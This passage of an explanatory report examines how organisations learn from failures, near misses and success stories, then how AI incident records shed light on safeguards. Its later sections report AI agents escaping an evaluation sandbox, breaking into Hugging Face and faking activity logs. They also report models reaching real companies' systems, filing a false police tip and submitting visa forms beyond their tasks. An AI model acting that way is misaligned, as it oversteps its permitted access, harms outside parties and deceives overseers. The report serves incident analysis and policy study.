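These conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them is selected on success, since people study aviation's reporting systems because flying became very safe. Engines, navigation and pilot training also improved over the same decades, and no randomized experiment has compared industries with and without confidential reporting. The case for separating the people who receive reports from those who punish is a little stronger, because the FAA tried combining the two roles and separated them within a year. The case for requiring someone to act on reports rests mostly on examples like the helicopter route, where a known danger persisted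 because nobody dealt with it.

### Hindsight, blame and silence

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to believe it was more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff showed this hindsight bias in 1975 by giving people accounts of historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who were told the outcome rated it as more likely than those who weren't, and thought they would have seen it coming.

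Knowing the outcome also changes how experts judge the quality of someone's work. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. Each case had two versions that described identical care, one with a temporary injury and one with a permanent injury. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who rated the care as appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

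The Washington collision shows how easily hindsight could mislead an investigator. An alarm sounded in the control tower about 26 seconds before the impact, and the controller took about six seconds to respond. The alarm now seems impossible to misread, but it had been audible in the background of 18 of the controllers' transmissions in the previous half hour, and research that Homendy cites estimates that 81% to 87% of such alarms are a nuisance. The NTSB recommended alarms that distinguish severe conflicts from minor ones, which is more useful than telling controllers to pay attention.

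Investigators of a forged refund claim could reduce hindsight bias by mixing it with 20 ordinary claims and asking experienced approvers to judge them all without knowing which was forged. If most of them approve the forgery too, replacing the original approver will not help.

Blame discourages people from reporting, and it gives investigators a reason to stop once they have found someone who made a mistake. If the retailer concludes that an approver was careless, it may never ask why she had 40 seconds per claim or why the agent marked the photograph as genuine.

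Failure reports also contain little about safeguards that worked. An accident file about the day the tower's alarm came too late leaves out the days when it prevented a collision. Near-miss reports fill part of this gap, as the airline crew's account from April 2024 does for cockpit warnings. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) suggests also studying flights on which an engine failed and the pilots responded in time. Most such flights land safely and never lead to an accident report.

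## Do people and organisations learn more from failure than from success?

Failure reports and success stories make AI safer only if readers draw the right lessons from them. One large experiment tested what people learn from reading success stories.

### Knowing that the examples are biased

In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) asked each of 1,650 people recruited online to bet on one of two unnamed start-up founders, a college graduate and a college dropout. Participants would win $1 if their founder's company became a "unicorn", a start-up worth over $1 billion. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance.

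Before the bet, about a third of the participants, chosen at random, saw five unicorns listed only with founders who had graduated. Another third saw the same companies listed only with founders who had dropped out, and the rest saw no examples. Each company had founders of both kinds. Spotify's founders, for instance, include Martin Lorentzon, who graduated, and Daniel Ek, who dropped out.

The participants then answered questions that tested whether they understood how one-sided the examples were. They also had to confirm that the founders in the bet would come from a representative database. The main analysis covers the 1,317 people who passed these checks.

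| Examples shown | Participants | Bet on the graduate | At least "fairly confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 451 | 87% | 85% |
| None | 460 | 47% | 74% |
| Dropouts | 406 | 32% | 78% |

The choice of examples moved the bets by 55 percentage points, even though everyone in the table had acknowledged the bias.

A forced choice can exaggerate a small change of mind, since someone with almost no opinion still has to pick a side. The researchers therefore also placed each answer on a scale from −100 (certain that the dropout was the better bet) to 100 (certain that the graduate was). The average was 45 among people who saw graduates and −21 among those who saw dropouts, so the examples did more than sway people who had almost no opinion. They had less effect on how confident people were, since participants who saw no examples were nearly as sure of their bets.

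Many participants also explained their choice with causes the researchers had not mentioned. Some thought that graduating takes persistence, and others that dropouts are more creative. Similarly, a reader of a showcase could just as easily attribute a retailer's success to having an approval rule (it was careful) as to not having one (it was quick).

Lifchits and colleagues point out that people who write success stories often choose which feature to highlight as well as which cases to include. In their illustration, a writer picks five successes, four of which share a feature. Only six of all 17 successes have that feature, and it is more common among the failures than among the successes. A writer could likewise find five thriving retailers that use approval limits or five that don't, depending on whether the writer favours such limits.

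The World Economic Forum is honest that its cases are self-selected, but the experiment suggests that such caveats do little to stop readers from being misled. The participants were online workers with a dollar at stake, and a manager who has run refund operations for ten years would probably rely less on five examples than they did. On the other hand, the experiment left out the persuasive storytelling of real success stories.

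### Near misses that feel like successes

People can also misread their own experience. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) uses "near miss" for an event in which chance helped to avert failure, a narrower meaning than safety reporters usually give it. Suppose a forged claim gets past both the refund agent and the approver, but the payment bounces because the fraudster mistyped an account number. This counts as a near miss, whereas a forgery that a well-trained approver spots does not.

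In their first study, students and NASA staff and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower only after a failure. Psychologists call this outcome bias, and the anaesthetists who reviewed identical care showed it too. The original 1988 experiment on outcome bias had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 and again found that people rated the same medical decisions more favourably when they ended well.

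In further experiments, people who knew of earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that these people felt safer without necessarily thinking that failure had become less likely. They had also considered whether the riskier choices were justified, since a hazard that has repeatedly done no damage may really be milder than it seemed.

People become more confident after a success even when it was obviously luck. In the experiments in *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, participants who guessed more coin tosses correctly then took bigger risks on the next five. This effect appeared in four of the five experiments, and the exception used a cruder, yes-or-no measure of risk-taking.

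The way a report describes a near miss can change how people react to it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) presented people with decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took fewer precautions, but seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this.

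The effect of alarming wording is less clear. Tinsley and colleagues write that it encourages more precautions. But according to AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace health specialists, it only restores precautions to the level of people who have heard of no near miss. A later hurricane experiment by Dillon and Tinsley, *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), fits the more modest claim. People who heard about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who heard nothing or people who heard about a near miss with visible damage.

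Vivid detail may make it harder to learn from near misses. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) found that people primed to think concretely rated a manager responsible for a near miss more highly than people primed to think abstractly did. Kirshner attributes this to neglect of base rates, meaning that people focus on the details of a case and forget how often such cases end badly.

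The retailer could record the bounced payment as "payment failed, no loss", or as "we approved a $900 forgery and only a typing mistake stopped it". It should also record how often payments bounce. If one in 50 does, a bounced payment to a fraudster suggests that around 49 other payments to fraudsters went through. That estimate is very rough because it comes from a single case, but it is a reason to audit past refunds, which staff might not do if the record said only "no loss".

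### Normalisation of deviance

When a risky practice keeps turning out well, people can gradually stop seeing it as risky. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the *Challenger* disaster. At the retailer, it might start in a busy December, when the manager raises the agent's refund limit from $200 to $300 to shorten the approval queue. Nobody notices any losses, so the limit stays at $300, and the following December it goes up to $500. By then the agent is paying $500 refunds without approval, although nobody decided that this was safe.

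In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the *Challenger* launch sincerely believed it was safe. This makes the problem harder to fix, because punishing reckless managers does little to change the behaviour of managers who think they are being careful.

Barkett and colleagues applied the idea to AI developers in September 2026. Besides false assurance from earlier successes, they describe three other conditions that encourage it. Commercial pressure forces people who urge caution to prove something is dangerous, when others should have to prove it is safe. The division of labour in large organisations keeps warnings from reaching people who could act on them. And outside overseers slowly come to trust the companies they are supposed to check.

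They argue that all four are present at the leading AI companies. When a model passes its safety tests and its release causes no disaster, the company concludes that the model is safe and the tests are adequate, which makes it harder to argue for stricter tests next time. The companies also largely define, run and enforce these tests themselves. Several safety researchers have publicly resigned, saying that products took priority over safety.

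The authors concede that this evidence is consistent with their theory but doesn't prove it, since resignations and revised safety policies could also come from companies that are learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish learning from normalising deviance, they propose comparing the dates of policy changes with other events. Changes should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, and competitors' moves if they are normalising deviance.

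Barkett and colleagues also cite a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and compromised another company's systems. This would count as normalisation only if earlier uneventful tests had made people less careful.

Their three historical cases, *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, all ended badly, so they leave out any organisations that relaxed needlessly strict rules and never had an accident. The authors acknowledge that the cases show how this drift happens, but not how often it leads to disaster. They cite a review of 33 studies that found drift in all five industries examined, from rail to health care, so it is at least widespread.

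One of their recommendations applies even if we don't know how often drift ends in disaster. Before each new stage of a rollout, the organisation should need positive evidence of safety, not just the absence of known problems. The retailer's manager would then have to audit a sample of refunds between $200 and $300 before letting the agent pay them on its own.

### Learning from failed rocket launches

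If near misses make people complacent, real failures might teach them more. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied this using orbital rocket launches, where failure is fairly common and easy to tell from success. Their data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, and 426 of them failed.

They concluded that organisations learned more from failures than from successes. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations with past failures were less likely to fail than those with none. They also used the model to estimate that, a year later, organisations kept 89% of what they learned from failures but only 34% of what they learned from successes.

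The researchers illustrate the result with two space shuttle flights. In 2002, a piece of insulating foam came off during the launch of *Atlantis* and damaged a booster, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to follow up on the incident. In January 2003, foam came off *Columbia*, which was destroyed, killing its crew of seven. Investigators then held more than 200 interviews, went through 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes.

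NASA could have discovered the danger of foam from either flight, but investigated it thoroughly only after the second. An organisation that examines only its failures will learn more from them than from its successes, even if both contain the same mistakes. Harvard Business Review's *Management Lessons from Mars* makes a similar point about two unmanned missions. The celebrated *Pathfinder* mission of 1997 may have involved as many mistakes as the *Polar Lander* mission that failed in 1999, but NASA never reviewed *Pathfinder* in detail.

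### Learning that appears in random data

Other researchers who analysed accident and performance records had also found that organisations learn from failure. Those who spent time inside organisations usually found the opposite. In one study of hospital nursing, for example, researchers concluded that hospitals were not learning from the daily problems their nurses encountered. Executives told Amy Edmondson, one of those researchers, that perhaps 2% to 5% of their organisation's failures deserved blame, but that people treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy, and as a result many failures went unreported.

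Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, suspected that the statistics explained part of this disagreement. The standard method predicts whether each attempt will fail from running totals of the organisation's earlier successes and failures. If failure becomes less likely as earlier failures accumulate, researchers conclude that the organisation learned from its earlier failures.

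To test the method, Bennett and Snyder generated random data. In one example, they simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier results, so there was no learning to detect. Six attempts failed. Yet in the standard analysis, each earlier failure appeared to cut the chance of another by about three percentage points, and each earlier success appeared to raise it slightly. Both results were statistically significant.

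Their explanation is easiest to follow in a shorter series. Suppose a hospital performs eight operations and the fourth and eighth fail.

| Operation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier successes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Earlier failures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Failed? | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |

One in four operations fails before the hospital has experienced a failure, and one in four afterwards, so there is no sign of learning. But the standard analysis estimates the effect of successes by comparing operations with the same number of earlier failures. Operations 1 to 4 all have no earlier failures, and operation 4 fails. The failure always comes last in its group, after the most successes, because the next operation has one more earlier failure and so belongs to the next group. A straight line fitted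 to operations 1 to 4, or to operations 5 to 8, shows the risk of failure rising by 30 percentage points with each earlier success, so successes appear to make failure more likely.

The second group's operations came after three more successes on average. If each success raised the risk of failure by 30 points, these operations should have failed 90 points more often, but the two groups failed equally often. The analysis therefore estimates that the hospital's one earlier failure lowered the risk by 90 points.

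The same happens in a longer series. Every group but the last must end in a failure, so its line slopes upwards whatever the data measure. Bennett and Snyder call this the induced slope effect.

Running totals cause a second problem, which econometricians call a unit root. The thresholds in a significance test depend on how much an estimate would vary by chance if there were no real effect. A running total includes every past outcome, so its chance variation keeps growing and the usual thresholds no longer apply. When Bennett and Snyder repeated their simulation 1,000 times, far more than the expected 5% of these meaningless results were statistically significant.

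Bennett and Snyder list Madsen and Desai's launch study among those that used this kind of analysis. Its main finding, that failures help and successes hardly do, resembles what the method produces when there is no real effect. The estimates of how long knowledge lasts come from adding a parameter to the same kind of model, so they need the same caution. Bennett and Snyder did not reanalyse the launches, and they note that differences in the details of each study may reduce the problem. The launch study is no longer strong evidence that rocket makers learned from their failures, though they may well have done so.

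The journal *Strategy Science* gave the paper that made this criticism its annual prize nine years after publication (Academy of Management, *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*, 2026). The award committee wrote that researchers who study companies' experience with mergers and alliances use the same flawed method.

### Liver transplants

Bennett and Snyder then analysed real data from a register of about 112,000 liver transplants in the United States from 1989 to 2011. They counted a transplant as a failure if the patient died on the day of the operation or the day after, which happened in about 1% of cases.

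They first applied the standard method to the 99 transplant centres that opened during the period. The results indicated that centres learned from deaths, but the estimated learning effect was about twice as strong when deaths were assigned to patients at random.

They then tried a method that avoids both problems by counting only the failures among a fixed number of recent attempts. It correctly found no learning in random data, and found the right amount in simulated data with learning built in. On the real transplants, it found no direct evidence of learning. If one patient died within a day, the next patient at that centre was about 0.7 percentage points more likely to die too. Earlier deaths, up to ten transplants back, generally made no difference.

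Learning presumably does not make surgeons worse. The increase may have occurred because a centre had a bad week, with tired staff or unusually sick patients, or because a death shook the team. The estimate is also imprecise and compatible with almost no increase.

The transplant study is evidence against quick learning from individual deaths, but it provides little evidence about slower reforms. The average gap between transplants was about nine days, so ten transplants cover roughly three months. A centre that investigated a death for a year and then changed its procedures would show no learning within that window. The same method would also miss the lessons of aviation's long accident investigations.

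### A surgeon's own failures and other people's

The launch and transplant studies looked at learning by organisations. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino (2013) followed individual surgeons as they took up a new kind of heart bypass operation, performed without stopping the heart. Their data covered 71 surgeons and 6,516 operations in Massachusetts over ten years. They counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards.

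Surgeons' results improved as their own successes accumulated and worsened as their own failures did. Their results also improved as failures accumulated among colleagues at the same hospital, but colleagues' successes made no significant difference.

This study also used running totals, but the induced slope effect cannot explain its result. That effect makes a surgeon's own failures look helpful and successes look harmful, and KC and colleagues found the opposite. Sicker patients might explain the result. The analysis adjusts for recorded risks and for lasting differences between surgeons, but if a surgeon gradually takes on harder cases in ways the records miss, patients will keep dying as the surgeon's count of past deaths rises.

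The finding about colleagues' failures is weaker because it reached only the 10% significance level, and tests that use running totals can overstate significance. The finding could also have another explanation, since a hospital may change its procedures after a death, which would help other surgeons there even if none of them thought about the case.

The paper's explanation is that people blame their own failures on circumstances, such as a very sick patient, but blame other people's failures on what those people did. They would then try to avoid a colleague's mistake but dismiss their own as bad luck. This is plausible, but hospital records don't show what the surgeons thought.

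Later studies of cardiac surgery also suggest that failure can damage performance. *The effect of failure on performance over time* (Avgerinos, Gokpinar and Fragkos, 2020) found that recent failures harmed performance, though less so when surgeons worked in a familiar team. Jisoo Park, who co-wrote another study of cardiac surgeons, told Carnegie Mellon University that repeated failures can both help and harm a person's learning. However, a patient's death is an extreme experience, and an approver who pays a forged claim for a television will probably recover faster than a surgeon would.

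### Learning less from the same information

Experiments can separate the information a failure provides from what people learn from it. Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach asked people questions with two possible answers and told them whether they were right or wrong. Either response reveals the correct answer, because if one option is wrong, the other must be right. Yet the University of Chicago's *Why you may learn less from failure than success* reports that people had learned less from failure when they were tested later. The researchers think people stop paying attention because failing feels bad.

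People still learned less from failure than from success when they were rewarded for learning. But the World Economic Forum's *Learning from failure might not be as good as learning from success* (2019) reports that they did learn from other people's failures. This fits the pattern among the surgeons, and because it comes from experiments, sicker patients and new hospital procedures cannot be the cause.

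Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Learn from Failure Is Mitigated*, repeated the work in two preregistered experiments with 520 people. The effect reappeared when they followed the original procedure closely, but disappeared when they described the same payment to participants differently. The effect is therefore real but fragile, and a quiz is very different from a company's response to a serious incident.

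This evidence does not settle whether organisations learn more from failure than from success. The best-known evidence that they do relies on a method that shows learning even in random numbers, and the transplant study was too limited to rule it out. It is clearer that people don't always use the information a failure provides. A few failures can provide more information about a safeguard against rare harm than thousands of successes, but the person who made the mistake may avoid thinking about it, and colleagues may remember a near miss as a success.

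The retailer could test which kind of account teaches its own staff more. It could give a random half of its approvers an account of a forgery that a colleague paid, with the name removed, and the other half an account of one that a colleague caught. It would then slip new forgeries into both groups' queues and count how many each group stops. If one group would catch 60% and the other 80%, about 80 forgeries per group would usually be enough to show the difference, or somewhat more because each approver would judge several.

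## What do AI incident records show about safeguards?

Three large collections of AI incidents are open to the public: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, and the AIAAIC Repository, which covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. A few laws also require AI developers to report serious incidents to governments. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists evaluating safeguards among the uses of such information, but so far the records show much more about what can go wrong than about what would prevent it.

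### How a failure gets into a database

The OECD's monitor searches news media for AI incidents and updates almost in real time. The other two collections also accept cases from the public, and the AI Incident Database keeps a leaderboard of contributors to encourage submissions. Its entries include a car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 and a delivery company's chatbot that swore at customers. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* cites both cases.

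The retailer's $900 loss on a forged photograph of a television is less likely to appear there. The retailer would have to notice the forgery and tell an outsider, and a journalist would have to think it worth an article. If the retailer notices half of its wrong refunds and tells outsiders about one in 50 of those, and journalists write about one in ten of the cases they hear of, one wrong refund in 1,000 will become public. When a chatbot swears at customers, the retailer doesn't have to notice or tell anyone, because the customers notice at once and can post a screenshot.

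How each database defines an incident also affects what it contains. As Sidhu and colleagues report, the AI Incident Database includes "alleged" harm, so an accusation can be enough for an entry. AIAAIC defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", so a failure that a company keeps secret doesn't count.

The number of entries in a collection depends heavily on its search method. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used 7,027 entries from the OECD's monitor, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 1,200 from the AI Incident Database. The same event can appear in all three. Sidhu and colleagues add that nobody has settled whether a recurring failure, or one that affects many deployments of the same model, counts as one incident or many.

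### What organisations did afterwards

Popchanovska and colleagues studied how organisations, courts and regulators respond to AI incidents. They took one news article for each of the 9,705 entries and used a language model to extract the actions taken after the incident. They could classify the responses in 6,893 entries. In nearly all the others, the model found no response in the article. A second model checked a random sample of 100 articles and judged 87% of the extracted statements faithful to the source.

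The researchers started from an existing list of safeguards and added categories for other responses they found, such as lawsuits, fines, compensation, withdrawn products and denials. More than three-quarters of the classified entries fall into at least one of the added categories. The researchers point out that engineering fixes, retraining and changes to monitoring mostly appear in internal documents, while lawsuits and fines are public, so these counts don't show whether companies are more likely to face a lawsuit than to fix the problem.

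One example is an article about disturbing videos on the YouTube Kids app. The model extracted four responses from it: an apology, the removal of more than 50 user channels, tighter enforcement of the rules, and a promise that thousands of people would flag bad content around the clock. These measures may have been good, but the article appeared soon after the company announced them, so it could not report how many disturbing videos children saw the following year.

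Popchanovska and colleagues classified the responses that the media reported. They write that their classification does not establish whether a response reduced harm or prevented a recurrence, and they did not check whether organisations carried out what they announced.

They also told the model to ignore preventive measures that were in place before the incident. This makes sense in a study of responses, but it means their data cannot show which safeguards had just failed. If a retailer adds an approval rule after a month of forged claims, the rule will appear in the data as a response, but it won't appear if the retailer already had it and the approvers missed the forgeries.

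### Who found the problem

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database and recorded who detected each one. Organisations' own monitoring found 24 (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and legal proceedings revealed the other 456.

This could mean that organisations rarely notice their own AI failures. But according to the paper, the database probably under-represents problems that organisations detect and fix internally. Suppose organisations find half of all problems themselves. Their share in the database would still be 5% if problems found by outsiders were 19 times as likely to become public. That is quite possible, since companies would otherwise have to volunteer their own mistakes.

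The paper also finds that 87.5% of incidents detected internally showed at least partial compliance with the EU AI Act's monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of the others. It suggests that internal monitoring may be the most valuable measure available, but cautions that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in general.

A more basic problem is that the comparison is partly circular. The coding rule for this requirement treated the way an incident came to light as evidence of monitoring, so an organisation that found its own problem was more likely to be rated compliant. The incidents also go back to 2020, but the EU adopted the AI Act only in June 2024, so many of the organisations rated non-compliant were breaking no rule at the time. The figures measure whether public reports mention monitoring, not whether monitoring reduced harm. Internal monitoring may well be worthwhile,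 but these figures are weak evidence for it.

### Judging what would have prevented an incident

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* judges that layered safeguards, such as permission checks and isolated environments, could have fully prevented 40 of the 52 incidents it reviewed and partly prevented another 11. The only exception involved CICERO, a game-playing system from Meta.

A method that finds safeguards useful in 51 of 52 cases doesn't help much in choosing between them. Once people know how a failure happened, they can nearly always describe a barrier that would have blocked it. Comparing deployments with and without a safeguard is a harder test because the rate of harm could be the same in both groups, which would mean the safeguard made no visible difference.

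The judgements also assume that the safeguard would have worked, and real safeguards often don't. The paper mentions a disputed case at Amazon Web Services. According to press reports, engineers let an AI agent try to delete and recreate part of the system before a 13-hour disruption. Amazon instead blamed misconfigured access controls. If Amazon is right, the company already had the type of safeguard that a reviewer would recommend, but had set it up wrongly.

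The sample also contains only failures, so it leaves out any attempted thefts that the same safeguards stopped.

### What the law requires

Mandatory reporting could avoid some of the bias in news coverage, since companies would have to report incidents whether or not journalists were interested. But the three main laws cover only very serious events, and two of them apply only to companies that develop the most advanced AI models.

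The EU AI Act, whose obligations are taking effect in stages, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report "serious incidents", but not near misses. Serious incidents are malfunctions that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers must report infrastructure disruptions within 2 days, deaths within 10 days and other serious incidents within 15 days.

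California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. They must report a "critical safety incident", which Sidhu and colleagues quote the law as defining in four ways:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
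- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

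New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that a law based on the computing power used to train a model can't deal properly with agents, whose risk depends on what they can do and where people use them. Developers of openly available models often can't see what happens when others run them, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover every company involved in a deployment.

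The retailer's forged refunds fall below all these thresholds because the retailer didn't develop the model, nobody was hurt, and $900 is not serious harm to property. Most of the failures an ordinary company could learn from are this small, so even perfect compliance with these laws would reveal very few of them.

Even reports that qualify may reveal little about safeguards. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists what a Californian report must contain: the nature of the incident, its date, and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. The developer does not have to say which safeguards were active. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, though the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report.

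### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems and carried out more than 17,000 actions within hours. Days later, OpenAI discovered that its models were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains how the models reached Hugging Face's systems.

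While testing its models' hacking ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. It kept the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service for fetching software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

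This happened in a test, not a deployment, but it harmed a real company. OpenAI was using a sandbox, so reviewers should be careful about saying that a sandbox would have prevented an incident.

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured. The fourth part of the definition, which covers deception, is harder to rule out because agents had faked parts of their activity logs. KQED writes that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion that Sidhu and colleagues quote covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and this one measured hacking. Even so, a reportable deception must also materially increase catastrophic risk, which would be hard to establish here.

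OpenAI disclosed the breach itself and notified the EU authorities. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, notes that the EU's rules do not require independent investigations of such incidents or require developers to routinely share lessons with each other. It recommends both, along with mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has also asked California to toughen SB 53.

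OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the incident. Mission Local reports that they could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been or how well it had responded. Their report is valuable on how the agents behaved. But even in one of the best-documented AI incidents of the year, outsiders could not study how well the safeguards worked, which is what people choosing safeguards most need to know.

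### Failures that come to light late

When KQED reported on the breach in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. KQED warned that Meta, Google DeepMind and others may have had failures they hadn't disclosed, and days later Meta disclosed one.

The incidents a company finds depend on which records it searches, as Anthropic's own search shows. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems, and announced them on 30 July. In August, while preparing files for METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case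 from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these and found the same four cases, but no others as severe. All four came from tests built by one outside partner. In these tests, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was misconfigured.

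These disclosures are unusual because they give the number of transcripts searched as well as the number of cases found, though it is hard to know which total to use as the denominator. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but that total includes a huge number of transcripts in which Claude had little opportunity to break into anything. The useful denominator is the number of hacking tests that were accidentally connected to the internet, and neither total is that number. US Representative Casar's office asked Anthropic in a follow-up letter which period, models and types of test the first search had covered. Without those details, outsiders can't compare Anthropic's rate with any other company's.

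According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access and without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 11% and 35%.

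That is a harm rate without a safeguard, and a comparison also needs the rate with one. The institute could repeat the challenge in a sealed copy of the internet, with the safeguards on in some runs and off in others. If the safeguards cut the rate from 21% to 5%, about 70 runs of each kind would usually be enough to detect the drop. A sealed copy would also avoid putting more outsiders at risk.

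Smaller failures can stay hidden for longer. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, claiming it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

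Most of the delay was in detection. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic discovered the tip in late September and told the police in early October. He also describes a model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed.

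Both cases appear to have become public because Anthropic looked for and disclosed them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such behaviour into four categories, including working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee, and describes the impact so far as minimal. Anthropic withholds the names of the organisations involved and some details, partly because these could expose weaknesses in the organisations' systems. This precaution is reasonable, but it makes it harder for others to work out which safeguard would have helped.

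A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and publishes what it finds will have more incidents on record than one that never looks. If customers, journalists or regulators treat the number of recorded incidents as a measure of safety, they penalise companies for searching and so discourage it.

### Federal plans in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but plans for federal incident reporting moved quickly in October 2026. According to Hoefer, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design the disclosure process. A day later, the technical standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during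 the training and testing of advanced agents.

These practices define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's safeguards. The definition excludes attacks in which an outsider tricks the agent, but it includes events that harm nobody outside the company, so it covers many events that California's law leaves out. The practices also define a "control near miss" as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and they set up channels for reporting both to the three agencies.

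The agencies ask developers to keep tamper-evident logs, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting. Hoefer expects such reports to show over time which failures recur and which safeguards catch them. They could help, because a near-miss report can describe a safeguard that worked. But the practices are voluntary and concern training and testing, so we would learn little from them about retailers, hospitals or banks.

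Hoefer also sees a tension in asking for candour, because a report on which safeguards failed and when engineers knew would help prevent the next incident but be equally useful to someone suing the company. GovAI suggests trying "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early and honest reports, much as the FAA waives some penalties for pilots who report their own mistakes.

### What is missing for judging a safeguard

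Even a complete list of failures would not be enough to judge the retailer's approval rule. The share of failures that happened with such a rule in place means little unless we also know how common the rule is. The table lists this and the other missing information.

| Information needed | What is available |
|---|---|
| Exposure: how many refunds, tasks or deployments could have led to harm | Totals from a few developers' and governments' tests |
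| Adoption rate: how many deployments use the safeguard | Rough substitutes, such as the share of one provider's tool calls with a safeguard |
| Active safeguards: what was in place and switched on when the harm occurred | Occasional details in news articles and investigations |
| Near misses: what almost went wrong, and what stopped it | Some database entries and voluntary disclosures |
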